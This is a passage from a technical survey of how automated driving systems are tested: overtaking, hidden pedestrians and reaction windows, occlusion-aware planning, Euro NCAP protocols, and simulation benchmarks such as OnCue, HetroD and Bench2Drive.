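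Motorcycles therefore need their own scenarios, with a narrower vehicle and more varied lane positions. Testers can already use the motorcycle target defined in the lane-departure protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers. The target is based on the average size of popular middleweight models. The protocol begins with standard tests, then varies the speeds, then adds a "robustness layer" of more realistic complications. The same progression would suit motorcycle cut-ins.

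### Overtaking against oncoming traffic

Regulation 157 covers only roads with separated directions of travel, so it does not deal with oncoming traffic. On a two-lane country road, overtaking takes much more space than a cut-in. Suppose a 4.5-metre ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) overtakes a 16-metre truck travelling at 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle pulls out 25 metres behind the truck and returns 25 metres ahead, it has to gain 70.5 metres, which takes 14.1 seconds at a difference of 5 m/s.

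During that time, the ego vehicle travels about 350 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. The road must therefore be clear for about 705 metres when the manoeuvre begins. A safety margin of two seconds adds another 100 metres, because the two cars approach each other at 50 m/s.

Sensors that detect oncoming cars at 250 metres would give only 5 seconds' warning. If a car appears when the ego vehicle is halfway past the truck, overtaking would take another 7 seconds, so the ego vehicle would have to brake and drop back behind the truck. A useful scenario would therefore vary when the oncoming car appears as well as its speed.

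RSS has a separate safe distance for vehicles driving towards each other, which is the sum of the distances both need to respond and stop. With the parameters above and both cars travelling at 25 m/s, it is about 163 metres. This is long enough for the cars to stop before they meet if the oncoming driver also brakes, but far too short to finish overtaking.

An ADS can avoid this danger by never overtaking on such roads, and a developer can exclude the manoeuvre from the ODD. The danger is harder to avoid in cities. A robotaxi that drives round a parked delivery van at 5 m/s might spend 30 metres, or 6 seconds, in the oncoming lane. A car coming the other way at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so the robotaxi needs about 113 metres of clear road. The van may block the robotaxi's view of much of that distance until the robotaxi has started to pull out.

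## Hidden road users and pedestrians who appear suddenly

A van parked at the kerb can hide a child who is about to cross. The ego vehicle cannot react to the child before first visibility, the moment its sensors can first detect a hidden road user. The reaction window is the time from first visibility to the expected collision. Both depend on where the vehicle, the child and the van are and how fast the vehicle and the child move, so testers can calculate them in advance.

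### When a hidden pedestrian comes into view

Suppose the ego vehicle drives past a row of parked cars at speed v, and a child walks straight out in front of the last one at speed u. The vehicle's sensor is in the middle of its front, a sideways distance L from the street side of the parked cars. The child's path is a distance s beyond the front of the last parked car. If neither the vehicle nor the child reacts, the middle of the vehicle's front hits the child.

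At t seconds before the collision, the ego vehicle is still v × t from the child's path, and the child is u × t from the middle of the ego vehicle's path. The line of sight just past the corner of the parked car crosses the child's path at a sideways distance of L × vt / (vt − s), by similar triangles. The child comes into view when u × t equals that distance. Solving for t gives the reaction window,

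W = L/u + s/v.

In the first row of the table, a car 1.8 metres wide passes 1 metre from the parked cars at 40 km/h, so L is 1.9 metres. The child walks at 5 km/h, 1 metre beyond the last parked car. Each later row changes one thing.

| Situation | Reaction window |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.46 s |
| The child runs at 10 km/h | 0.77 s |
| The ego vehicle passes 2 m from the parked cars | 2.18 s |
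| The child's path is 2 m beyond the last car | 1.55 s |
| The ego vehicle drives at 20 km/h | 1.55 s |

The time between a child coming into view and reaching the car's path depends mostly on the child's speed and sideways distance from that path. Halving the car's speed hardly lengthens this time, but it helps because the braking distance falls to a quarter while the distance at which the child comes into view falls only by about half.

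The window is about 0.3 seconds shorter if the point of impact would be a quarter of the way across the car's front from the near side. The formula also assumes that the child is a point and detection is instant. In practice, part of the child's body comes into view slightly earlier, but software often needs several images to confirm a detection.

### The highest speed that allows a stop

Suppose the child is a distance d ahead at first visibility. The ego vehicle travels v × τ during its delay τ, then needs v²/(2b) to stop at a braking rate of b. It can stop in time if these distances add up to no more than d, so the highest speed is

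v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2bd).

For a distance of 8 metres, the results are:

| Delay before braking | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 35 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 29 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 1 s | 21 km/h | 19 km/h |

Cutting the reaction time from 1 second to 0.2 raises the safe speed on a dry road by two-thirds, but the speed chosen beforehand can matter more. A computer-driven car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes after 0.2 seconds would hit the child at about 38 km/h, while a person driving at 20 km/h who takes 1 second to brake would stop half a metre short. The computer-driven car would have slowed by only 12 km/h, too little to meet even the European Union's lenient requirement to slow by 20 km/h before hitting a hidden pedestrian.

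The same question arises in real crashes. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV.

### Planning for road users who may not exist

The hazard analysis by Nolte and colleagues led to a requirement that the vehicle respond to road users it cannot yet see. Many planners (the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed) do this by inserting imaginary road users into the hidden areas. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls them phantom agents and divides them into vehicles and pedestrians.

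*OA-MPC* (2022), which describes a planner for mobile robots, shows how the worst-case version works:

1. The software compares neighbouring distance readings from the lidar, a laser scanner. A sudden jump marks the edge of a hidden area.
2. It assumes that a pedestrian is standing right at that edge and may move in any direction at up to a set top speed.
3. For each future time step, it enlarges the region the pedestrian could have reached by then, which is called the reachable set.
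4. It chooses a movement that keeps the robot out of that region at every step.

A planner can shrink the region that a hidden road user might occupy by assuming more about that road user. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) assumes that hidden vehicles obey the driving direction of their lane, so each vehicle's region grows forwards in a half-circle. This lets the ego vehicle drive less cautiously, but a cyclist riding the wrong way could appear outside the predicted region.

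*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) tested worst-case planning in three simulated intersections with parked and moving obstacles. The planner always had a fail-safe manoeuvre, avoided every collision and, in the researchers' judgement, still got through traffic fast enough. Three intersections are too few to show that these results would hold on crowded streets. The paper also suggests tracking hidden areas over time. If the ego vehicle has watched both ends of a hidden gap and nobody has entered, the gap may be empty.

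How slowly a worst-case planner drives depends mostly on the top speed it assumes for pedestrians. Consider a child who could step out at any moment from a row of parked cars, at a sideways distance c from the ego vehicle's side. The child comes into view when level with the parked cars and reaches the ego vehicle's path after c/u seconds. If the ego vehicle was closer than v × c/u at first visibility, its front has already passed, though the child could still walk into its side. If it was farther away, it must be able to stop. The hardest case is a distance of exactly v × c/u, and the highest speed that still allows a stop is

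v = 2b × (c/u − τ).

With braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, this gives:

| Assumed top speed of the child | Passing at 1 m | Passing at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 30 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 8 km/h | 14 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 9 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 15 km/h | 2 km/h | 16 km/h |

Children can run at 15 km/h, but a vehicle that allowed for this beside every parked car would barely move. With a delay of one second and a gap of 1 metre, no speed satisfies the formula, even for a walking child. Human drivers therefore cannot meet this standard, and they rely on children rarely stepping out at exactly the wrong moment. Where the street is wide enough, moving one metre away from the parked cars helps far more than any likely improvement in reaction time.

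Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits what the ego vehicle has to expect from hidden road users. Where visibility is limited, the ego vehicle must drive slowly enough to respond properly to a road user who comes into view at a reasonable speed. If the road user emerges faster than that, the ego vehicle is not responsible under RSS, provided it responds properly from the moment the road user becomes visible. The reasonable speed can depend on the place and can be higher beside a school than beside a motorway.

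This makes the rule usable, but most of the difficulty is now in choosing the assumed speed. In the table, raising it from 5 to 10 km/h cuts the permitted speed at 1 metre from 30 to 9 km/h. Regulators, developers and parents might well choose different values, and no calculation can show which is right.

Another approach is to weigh hidden dangers by how likely they are. A planner can treat the hidden area as uncertain and choose the action with the best expected result, taking into account what it will be able to see later. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that such planners are less cautious but provide no safety guarantee, and that developers have to simplify the problem to make it computable. The planners also need estimates of these probabilities, and neither police reports nor driving logs show how often a child is standing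 behind a van.

The ego vehicle can also move to get a better view, for example by edging away from the parked cars, which researchers call active perception. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that combines exploration with a fallback, tested in simulation and on real vehicles. The planner turns the reachable sets of phantom vehicles into speed limits, then calculates two paths together, one that makes progress and one that stays safe if a hidden vehicle appears. The ego vehicle therefore doesn't have to brake for every phantom, as long as the safe path remains available. The method still depends on the speed the planner assumes for hidden vehicles.

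### Euro NCAP's child behind parked cars

The best-known physical test of this situation is in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The protocol tests automatic emergency braking in new human-driven cars, so it covers only part of what an ADS has to do.

A small family car and a small SUV, both dark, are parked at the side of the track. The test car passes the SUV first, then the family car, and a child dummy comes out in front of the family car. The test car drives at 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10, and the engineers time the dummy to meet the test car's front at 25%, 50% or 75% of the car's width. They run each of the 18 combinations of speed and impact point by day and by night.

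The protocol describes the child as running, but the standard speed is 5 km/h, a walking pace. The dummy's limbs move so that sensors can recognise its motion as human. Just Auto's *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target* describes a newly approved version with foam-covered motors in the legs and a surface tuned to reflect radar and lidar more realistically.

The score depends on the speed at impact. In a test at 60 km/h, for example:

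| Impact speed | Colour | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| No impact | Green | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 75% |
| Over 10 and up to 20 km/h | Orange | 50% |
| Over 20 and up to 30 km/h | Brown | 25% |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

The manufacturer predicts a colour for every combination, either by simulating it or by simply claiming a result. Euro NCAP then checks a few combinations chosen at random. For the standard part of the test, it checks three by day and three by night, excluding any predicted to be red. If one of three checks fails, the manufacturer loses a third of the points for that part. If two fail, it loses two-thirds of the points if the predictions came from simulation and all of them if it offered only a claim. Checking only a few combinations saves a great deal of track time, and the penalties give manufacturers a reason to be honest.

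A car can earn 2.5 points in the hidden-child test. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives the total for frontal collisions as 60 points, out of 100 for crash avoidance as a whole. A car could therefore fail to react to hidden children and still get a high score for crash avoidance.

Euro NCAP also varies the test to see whether a car copes with more than the standard case. The child may walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start closer to the road, or cross at an angle. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds layouts in which the child comes out from between the two parked vehicles or the taller SUV stands next to the child's path. Manufacturers normally support their claims about these layouts with data from real roads, though Euro NCAP may ask for a track test.

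In these layouts, the test car passes 1 metre from the larger parked vehicle, and the child's path is 1 metre beyond the nearer one. The first example in this section uses the same distances, so its formula gives the effect of the child's extra 3 km/h. When the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the reaction window falls from 1.43 to 0.92 seconds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds would stop in time for the slower child but hit the faster one at about 34 km/h. Euro NCAP accepts any colour except red for a faster child, and this result would be just inside red.

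The tester chooses the speed in all these runs, so the runs cannot show whether an ADS would have slowed down beside the parked cars. Cut-in tests with a fixed starting speed have the same limitation.

### Controlling the reaction window

A driving log fixes the moment each hidden road user came into view, so replaying it tests only one reaction window. Changing a hidden pedestrian's speed alters both when the pedestrian first becomes visible and when they arrive, which makes it hard to tell what caused a different result. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) developed software that sets these two times separately and inserts hidden road users into real Waymo traffic recordings.

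The tester chooses a recording, a kind of road user (the target), a point of contact and a reaction window. A simulated reference car follows the recorded route without reacting to the target, and the contact time is when it reaches the contact point. If the window is 2 seconds, the target must come into view 2 seconds before the contact time. The software works out where on its route the target would first be visible at that moment, and finds a hidden starting position from which it could get there. An AI model trained on recorded traffic then proposes 64 movements that pass through both points on time, and the software checks them for visibility, realistic motion and collisions with fixed objects.

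The target counts as visible when, in three successive frames, at least one of five lines from a sensor 2.3 metres above the road reaches it within 80 metres. Both times were within 0.2 seconds of the request in 90 to 97% of valid results, depending on the kind of road user.

Only 13.4% of requests for vehicles had a suitable hidden start, which requires a crossing lane and something large enough to hide the approach. Fewer than half of those led to a valid test. That still produced 13,572 vehicle tests from 33,648 logs, or about 85 hours of driving. When Ma and colleagues simply replayed the same logs with the reference car, they found only three qualifying conflicts with hidden road users of any kind. These had reaction windows of 4.0, 4.7 and 6.7 seconds, so all three were easy to avoid. In 19% of the logs, hidden road users could have reached the reference car's path, which suggests that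 the danger is common but rarely turns into a conflict.

Ma and colleagues also compared OnCue with five existing scenario generators on 2,624 requests for hidden vehicles. OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8% of requests, and the best of the other generators did so in 42.1%. This comparison favours OnCue, because it includes only requests that OnCue had already fulfilled and none of the other generators was built to accept a requested time. Over all 6,054 requests with a suitable start, OnCue matched the requested window in 40.2% and the best competitor in 27.3%.

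A bigger weakness is that the recorded traffic cannot react to the inserted target. About 46% of the inserted vehicles, 21% of the cyclists and 15% of the pedestrians overlapped with another road user at some point. The main results for pedestrians and cyclists remained when Ma and colleagues removed these cases, but too few vehicle tests were left to check the vehicle results properly.

### Could the vehicle have avoided it?

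For each encounter, OnCue searches up to 1,316 avoidance manoeuvres. It starts with 288 combinations of braking, accelerating, swerving and changing lanes, and tries the rest only if none of these works from first visibility. It then assigns a label:

- **Reactive** means that at least one manoeuvre avoids the collision if it begins at first visibility.
- **Anticipatory** means that none does, but one would have worked if the ego vehicle had been able to see through the obstacle and start earlier.
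- **Unresolved** means that the search found nothing in either case.

The search is optimistic because it is given everyone else's future movements and assumes that the car reacts without delay. Even so, a safe manoeuvre remained in 85% of the Reactive tests after a delay of 0.3 seconds and in 78% after 0.5 seconds. The Anticipatory labels are less stable. When the reference car drove 20% more slowly, about half of the Anticipatory encounters with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. This agrees with the calculation above, since a slower car can avoid some people it would otherwise detect too late.

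The labels also correct a common method of identifying crashes caused by occlusion. Testers run a planner twice, once normally and once with the obstacles made transparent, and keep the cases where it crashes only in the normal run. Of 515 encounters, 56 met this condition. In 35 of those, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hidden road user first became visible, so the planner had missed a chance to react and the blocked view was only part of the cause.

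### Opposite results from two planners

Ma and colleagues then tested planners with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds in the same 291 situations. The collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% at 1 second to 5.5% at 3 seconds for PDM-Closed, which simulates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. The rate rose from 66% to 82% for LatentDriver, which learned from recorded driving.

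In 29 of the cyclist situations, LatentDriver avoided the collision with a 1-second warning window but crashed with a 3-second one. It was typically about a second ahead of the reference car in these cases, so it had probably passed the contact point before the cyclist got there. With the longer window, it usually did not brake. Its apparent success at 1 second was therefore mostly due to timing. LatentDriver also receives data only from an area of 80 by 20 metres around the vehicle, so its input may have left out some targets that were within the sensors' view.

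The comparison does not fully isolate warning time, because the target covers the same distance between first visibility and contact in every version and therefore moves faster when the window is shorter. The results still support testing several windows, since a tester who used only the 1-second window would have concluded that the two planners were about equally good.

### What caution costs

Caution should help most in the Anticipatory tests. The table gives the collision rates of five planners in these tests and the median distance each covered in 4 seconds when Ma and colleagues removed the target. Three of the planners are versions of a simple car-following model: an ordinary one, one that aims for only 30% of the usual speed, and one that adds phantom road users near parked vehicles and crossing lanes.

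| Planner | Collisions with pedestrians | Distance in those tests | Collisions with vehicles | Distance in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 41 m | 100% | 63 m |
| Slow | 12% | 24 m | 11% | 37 m |
| With phantoms | 24% | 17 m | 16% | 49 m |
| PDM-Closed | 84% | 41 m | 69% | 61 m |
| LatentDriver | 74% | 46 m | 90% | 64 m |

The ordinary planner crashes in every test, which the test design makes almost inevitable because this planner drives much like the reference car. In the tests with hidden vehicles, adding phantoms prevents most of the collisions and keeps nearly 80% of the ordinary planner's progress, while the slow planner keeps less than 60%. In the tests with pedestrians, the planner with phantoms has more collisions and makes less progress than the slow one, probably because cities have so many parked cars that could hide a phantom. Small differences between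 the planners mean little, because there were only 61 pedestrian tests and 31 vehicle tests, and a slow car can also avoid a collision by arriving after the target has crossed.

Ma and colleagues also used the safe manoeuvres from OnCue's search to train LatentDriver. They compared the result with a version given the same amount of extra training on ordinary recordings only.

| Result | Ordinary recordings only | With OnCue's manoeuvres |
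|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the target, in 484 Reactive tests | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Safe responses, in the same tests | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Arrived late, or never triggered the target | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| At-fault contact with other road users | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Distance in 8 seconds with no target | 71 m | 58 m |

Much of the large fall in collisions comes from driving more slowly. When Ma and colleagues slowed the comparison version until it covered the same distance, it achieved 57% of the improvement. The rest seems to come from better responses, since slowing down alone rarely produced a safe response.

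Training also made the planner stop more often in ordinary traffic. It stopped in about 29 of 148 natural encounters from the recordings, compared with 4 for the other version. The recorded cars behind it could not brake and often ran into it. When Ma and colleagues let those cars brake, most of the extra collisions disappeared. Another planner with the same training still collided in 11% of these encounters, compared with 1%, when the cars behind reacted a second late. An ADS that brakes for a hidden pedestrian when there is none can put the people behind it at risk, so a test programme should include a following car.

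Some of this delay seems avoidable. Ma and colleagues trained another version only on manoeuvres that begin once the target is visible. This version covered 65 metres instead of 58 and was late less often, while its collision rate rose only from 24% to 27%.

### Trucks, buses and left turns

Trucks and buses hide more than cars do. A roof sensor 2.3 metres above the road, 10 metres from a parked car 1.4 metres high, can detect the head of an adult standing a metre behind the car. It can't detect a child 1.15 metres tall in the same spot, because its lowest line of sight over the car is about 1.3 metres above the ground there. A bus parked in the car's place would hide both the adult and the child.

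Large vehicles also move, and the hidden area moves with them. If a truck in the next lane stops at a crossing, the ego vehicle may have no view of the people walking in front of it. The stopped truck is a clue that somebody is crossing, so a careful driver would slow down even without seeing anyone. A planner that treats every hidden area the same way would miss this clue. Buses at stops pose a similar risk because passengers often cross in front of them. Special traffic laws apply to stopped school buses.

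In a left turn across oncoming traffic (in countries that drive on the right), the hidden road user is usually a car. Suppose the ego vehicle starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to move 12 metres to clear the oncoming lane. That takes about 3.5 seconds, and in that time an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 48 metres. A truck waiting opposite to turn left can easily hide that much road. The ego vehicle can wait for the truck to leave, or edge forward until it can see past it, but edging too far puts its front in the oncoming lane.

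The oncoming car can also be directly behind a truck. If it follows 1.5 seconds after the truck's rear, an ego vehicle that starts turning as soon as the truck has passed will still be in the lane when the car arrives. A useful test would therefore vary the gap behind the truck as well as the hidden car's speed.

In some Euro NCAP tests, the test car drives straight across a junction while three parked vehicles, a metre apart, hide a car or motorcycle crossing from the side. The test car earns points for a combination of test conditions only if it avoids the collision completely. The hidden vehicle must be at a steady speed by the time it comes into view, about 3.5 seconds before the expected collision. This gives the test car more than twice as long to react as in the child test.

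WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a set of simulated tests from the University of Waterloo in Canada, adds harder versions. In two of them, vehicles tightly block the view to both sides as the ego vehicle crosses a junction. In another, the ego vehicle turns left while a larger vehicle or a group of vehicles hides an oncoming car behind it in the same lane. The additions come from a 2026 conference paper by Krzysztof Czarnecki, who used public crash videos to adapt the European junction tests to North America.

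## Dense and disorderly city traffic

Most catalogued scenarios involve the ego vehicle and one threat, which suits motorways better than crowded streets. Twenty road users, including the ego vehicle, form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and the ego vehicle belongs to only 19 of them. The other 171 matter because a scooter that swerves round a pedestrian may end up in front of the ego vehicle.

Testing every pair of road users would still miss conflicts that arise only with three. Suppose a scooter on the ego vehicle's right wobbles towards it while another overtakes on the left. The ego vehicle could avoid the first scooter by moving left, but the second is in the way, so it has to brake even though a third rider may be close behind.

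### Negotiation and the freezing robot problem

Drivers in dense traffic negotiate for space. They decide which gap between oncoming vehicles is long enough to use (gap acceptance), and many accept a shorter one after a long wait. They creep forward to show that they want to go, and they make eye contact to check that others have noticed them. A driverless car can creep forward, but it has no driver for a pedestrian to make eye contact with.

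A planner cannot negotiate for space with other road users if it treats everywhere they might go as an obstacle. Suppose a pedestrian may walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After three seconds, that pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle 9 metres across, which is wider than many streets. A few pedestrians are enough to leave no safe path, so the vehicle stays where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. More accurate predictions shrink the circles, but they don't solve the problem if the planner doesn't account for people making room for a car that starts to move.

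*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It tested PDM-Closed, one of the planners from the OnCue experiments. The planner scored about 93 out of 100 on routine scenes but 43 on 80 hard ones, which included jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Giving it perfect knowledge of what everyone else would do added only one point on the routine scenes and four on the hard ones. However, PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, which probably explains much of its low score on the hard scenes.

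Standing still or hesitating isn't always safe. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared aggressive, normal and cautious settings of the same driving software in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo recordings. The cautious setting collided slightly more often than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation. Cautious drivers can also block one another. The planner PDM-Closed scored 34 among aggressive simulated drivers but 17 among cautious ones.

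### A left turn through a stream of scooters

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left across oncoming scooters without a green arrow to hold them back. As in the left turn in the previous section, it needs about 3.5 seconds from rest to move 12 metres and clear their path. The scooters ride at 30 km/h and arrive at random, one per second on average. If q is the number arriving per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

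(e^(qT) − 1) / q − T.

| Gap the planner requires | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3.5 s, with no margin | 29 seconds |
| 5.5 s, with a margin of 1 s at each end | 4 minutes |
| 7.5 s, with a margin of 2 s at each end | 30 minutes |

Each extra second of margin almost triples the wait, so a planner that adds margin to allow for slight uncertainty in each scooter's predicted arrival time would still be waiting when the light turned red.

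A human driver would creep forward until somebody gave way. A rider 20 metres away would normally arrive in 2.4 seconds. To arrive just after the car has cleared, the rider has to brake at 1.5 m/s² if they react at once, or at 2.9 m/s² if they react after one second. Both figures are below 3 m/s², the limit that UN Regulation 157 sets on the braking an automated vehicle may impose on the vehicle behind when it changes lanes. If one rider in ten is willing to give way, the average wait falls to about 10 seconds.

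The next rider may not have seen the car, though, and may overtake the one who is braking. Suppose the ego vehicle notices this two seconds into the turn, when it has moved 4 metres and reached 4 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it avoids the overtaking scooter and stops after another 1.3 metres. Its front is now 5.3 metres into a carriageway 7 metres wide, and every rider behind that scooter has to squeeze through the remaining 1.7 metres or stop.

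Pedestrians crossing the street that the car is turning into can cause a similar problem. If the crossing begins 3 metres beyond the carriageway, a 4.5-metre car that stops for them leaves its last 1.5 metres in the scooters' path. A good planner would check that the exit is clear before starting the turn.

To turn this into a logical scenario, testers need to know what share of riders give way, how quickly they react and on which side they pass. A log of one turn cannot provide this, because its riders were reacting to a different vehicle. If the test replays the log, the riders may ride straight into the ego vehicle, but if they always give way, even a reckless planner will pass the test.

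### Recording mixed traffic

Sensors on cars record crowded streets poorly because nearby vehicles block much of their view, so several research groups use drones. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed five junctions and a busy straight road in Taiwan from 100 to 120 metres up, in flights of about 20 minutes. Their software corrects lens distortion, steadies the picture, detects and classifies each road user, and links the detections into tracks, filling short gaps with predicted movement. The results then go through two rounds of automatic and manual checks. The team also drew detailed maps from aerial photographs and added the state of the traffic lights.

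The recordings show scooters weaving between cars, pushing into queues and making hook turns, in which a rider turning left first crosses to the far side of the junction and waits there. Pedestrians and people on two or three wheels make up a much larger share than in Waymo's data:

| Dataset | Recorded from | Hours | Pedestrians and riders, as a share of all road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, United States | Cars | 574 | 11.5% |
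| inD, Germany | Drones | 10 | 39.4% |
| SinD, China | Drones | 7 | 62.1% |
| HetroD, Taiwan | Drones | 17.5 | 69.9% |

METEOR, an earlier dataset from India, covers similarly disorderly traffic, but its researchers filmed from a car. Chen and colleagues point out that it has no detailed maps and underrepresents interactions involving pedestrians and riders. Drone footage, by contrast, shows everyone's movements but not what a car's sensors could have detected, so testers have to calculate occlusion separately. Six sites in Taiwan are also a poor guide to traffic in Delhi or Hanoi, where the vehicles and customs differ.

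### Testing models trained elsewhere

Chen and colleagues measured how well a leading prediction model, MTR, forecasts movements in the Taiwanese recordings after training on different data. Their error measure combines the distance between the predicted and actual end points with a penalty for giving the best prediction a low probability.

| Training data | Error in Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.71 |
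| SinD | 3.30 |
| HetroD, other sites | 1.17 |
| HetroD, same sites | 0.44 |

The Waymo-trained model's error is 15 times that of the local model, but the local model was trained on the same streets used in the test. The Waymo-trained model's error is about six times that of a model trained at other Taiwanese sites.

Disorderly traffic explains only part of the gap. Models trained on drone footage may do better on other drone footage because they learned from complete tracks. The gap is also large in the other direction: on Waymo's data, the HetroD-trained model had an error of 26.49, compared with 2.28 for the Waymo-trained model. But errors also depend on the type of road user. On a harder selection of Taiwanese cases, the Waymo-trained model had an error of 8.69 for two-wheelers and 3.64 for cars and other larger vehicles, which is consistent with weaving and filtering through traffic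 being hard for it to predict.

Planners also do worse in dense, disorderly traffic. The planner PDM-Closed caused a collision in 0.6% of scenarios from nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, and in 4.0% of the Taiwanese scenarios. More than half of the Taiwanese collisions were sideways contacts with pedestrians or riders, and only a tenth were frontal contacts with them. Braking tests alone would miss most of these collisions. The 4.0% rate is probably too high, because the recorded riders could not move out of the way.

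### From car-following rules to learned road users

Simulated road users that react are the obvious solution. The most common kind follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for how a driver follows the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²].

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap they want. The constant a is their usual acceleration, and δ, often 4, determines how acceleration decreases near the desired speed. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 m/s wants to drive at 14 m/s, wants a gap of 17 metres and usually accelerates at 1.5 m/s². With a gap of 20 metres, the driver holds a steady speed. If the gap suddenly shrinks to 10 metres, the formula gives braking of 3.2 m/s².

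The formula includes only the vehicle ahead. An IDM scooter in the left-turn example would ignore the creeping car until it counted as the vehicle ahead, then brake in a straight line, and would never swerve. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show similar behaviour at a junction, where an IDM car forces its way through as if the ego vehicle were not there. They replaced the most relevant IDM vehicles in nuPlan with ones that had learned from recorded traffic, then ran the hardest scenes again:

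| Who drives the ego vehicle | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human, replayed | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, based on rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, trained on human driving | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The ranking of the two planners reverses. The first row is the best evidence that the IDM traffic was at fault, since a real drive through these scenes scored only 68.8 with that traffic. PlanTF's gain is harder to interpret because PlanTF and the new traffic both imitate human recordings and may share behavior that real drivers don't show.

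Learned road users come in two main kinds. Imitation models such as SMART split movement into half-second pieces and predict each road user's next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. In self-play, one program controls every vehicle and learns by trial and error. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a self-play planner almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but did so at least ten times as often in IDM traffic. More training did not eliminate the difference. Developers should therefore test a planner in several kinds of simulated traffic, including some they did not use in training. Pedestrians and cyclists in these tests still followed their recorded movements, so the benchmark cannot reproduce a negotiation with scooters.

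### Scoring realism

The best-known measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software estimates how probable the real continuation was, given those 32 versions. It does this for ten features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and running red lights, and combines the results into one score, where higher is better.

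The top three entries are nearly tied in Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a list of results up to early 2026, with SMART-R1 at 0.7858 and the next two at 0.7852 and 0.7851. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SMART-R1 as a version of SMART trained further with rewards for realism. A similar method, *RLFTSim* (2026), reached 0.7818. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open.

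For comparison, Cornelisse calculated in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that random movement scores 0.45 and the real recording, copied 32 times, scores 0.82. The best entries are therefore close to the practical maximum, but a high score doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and each counts only once per simulated future. A car that crashes once in every simulated future lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while one that crashes at every moment of a single future barely changes it.

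Cornelisse also found collisions in 4.2% of recorded tracks, and considers them almost certainly labelling errors. In 16.3% of tracks, a vehicle or person was off the road. Simulated road users that copied the recorded humans but never crashed or left the road would score only 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play agents scored lower than an imitation model (0.725 against 0.755) even though they had fewer collisions.

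The test's limited scope matters even more in dense traffic. It uses Waymo's recordings, in which scooters are rare. Its eight-second span is also shorter than the average wait in the left-turn example, and none of its features directly measures who gives way to whom.

### Bench2Drive and longer drives

Bench2Drive tests end-to-end AI models on 220 routes of about 150 metres in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Each route contains one difficult situation. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and broken rules. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without colliding or breaking a rule.

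*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) reports a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8% for its model, TransFuser v6. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) reports 94.5 and 85.9% from a rerun of the same model. Most other systems score well below this. The model in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, scored 77.9 and 55%.

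Longer drives are much harder. TransFuser v6 scored 62 on routes of about 2 kilometres, but only 3.5 on routes averaging 12.4 kilometres in a simulated town absent from its training data. Each of these longer routes has about 100 difficult situations. A car with an 86.8% chance of passing each one would pass 100 in a row about once in 1.4 million attempts. Penalties also multiply, which lowers scores sharply on long routes. Even a program with direct access to the simulator's data scored only 36 on these routes.

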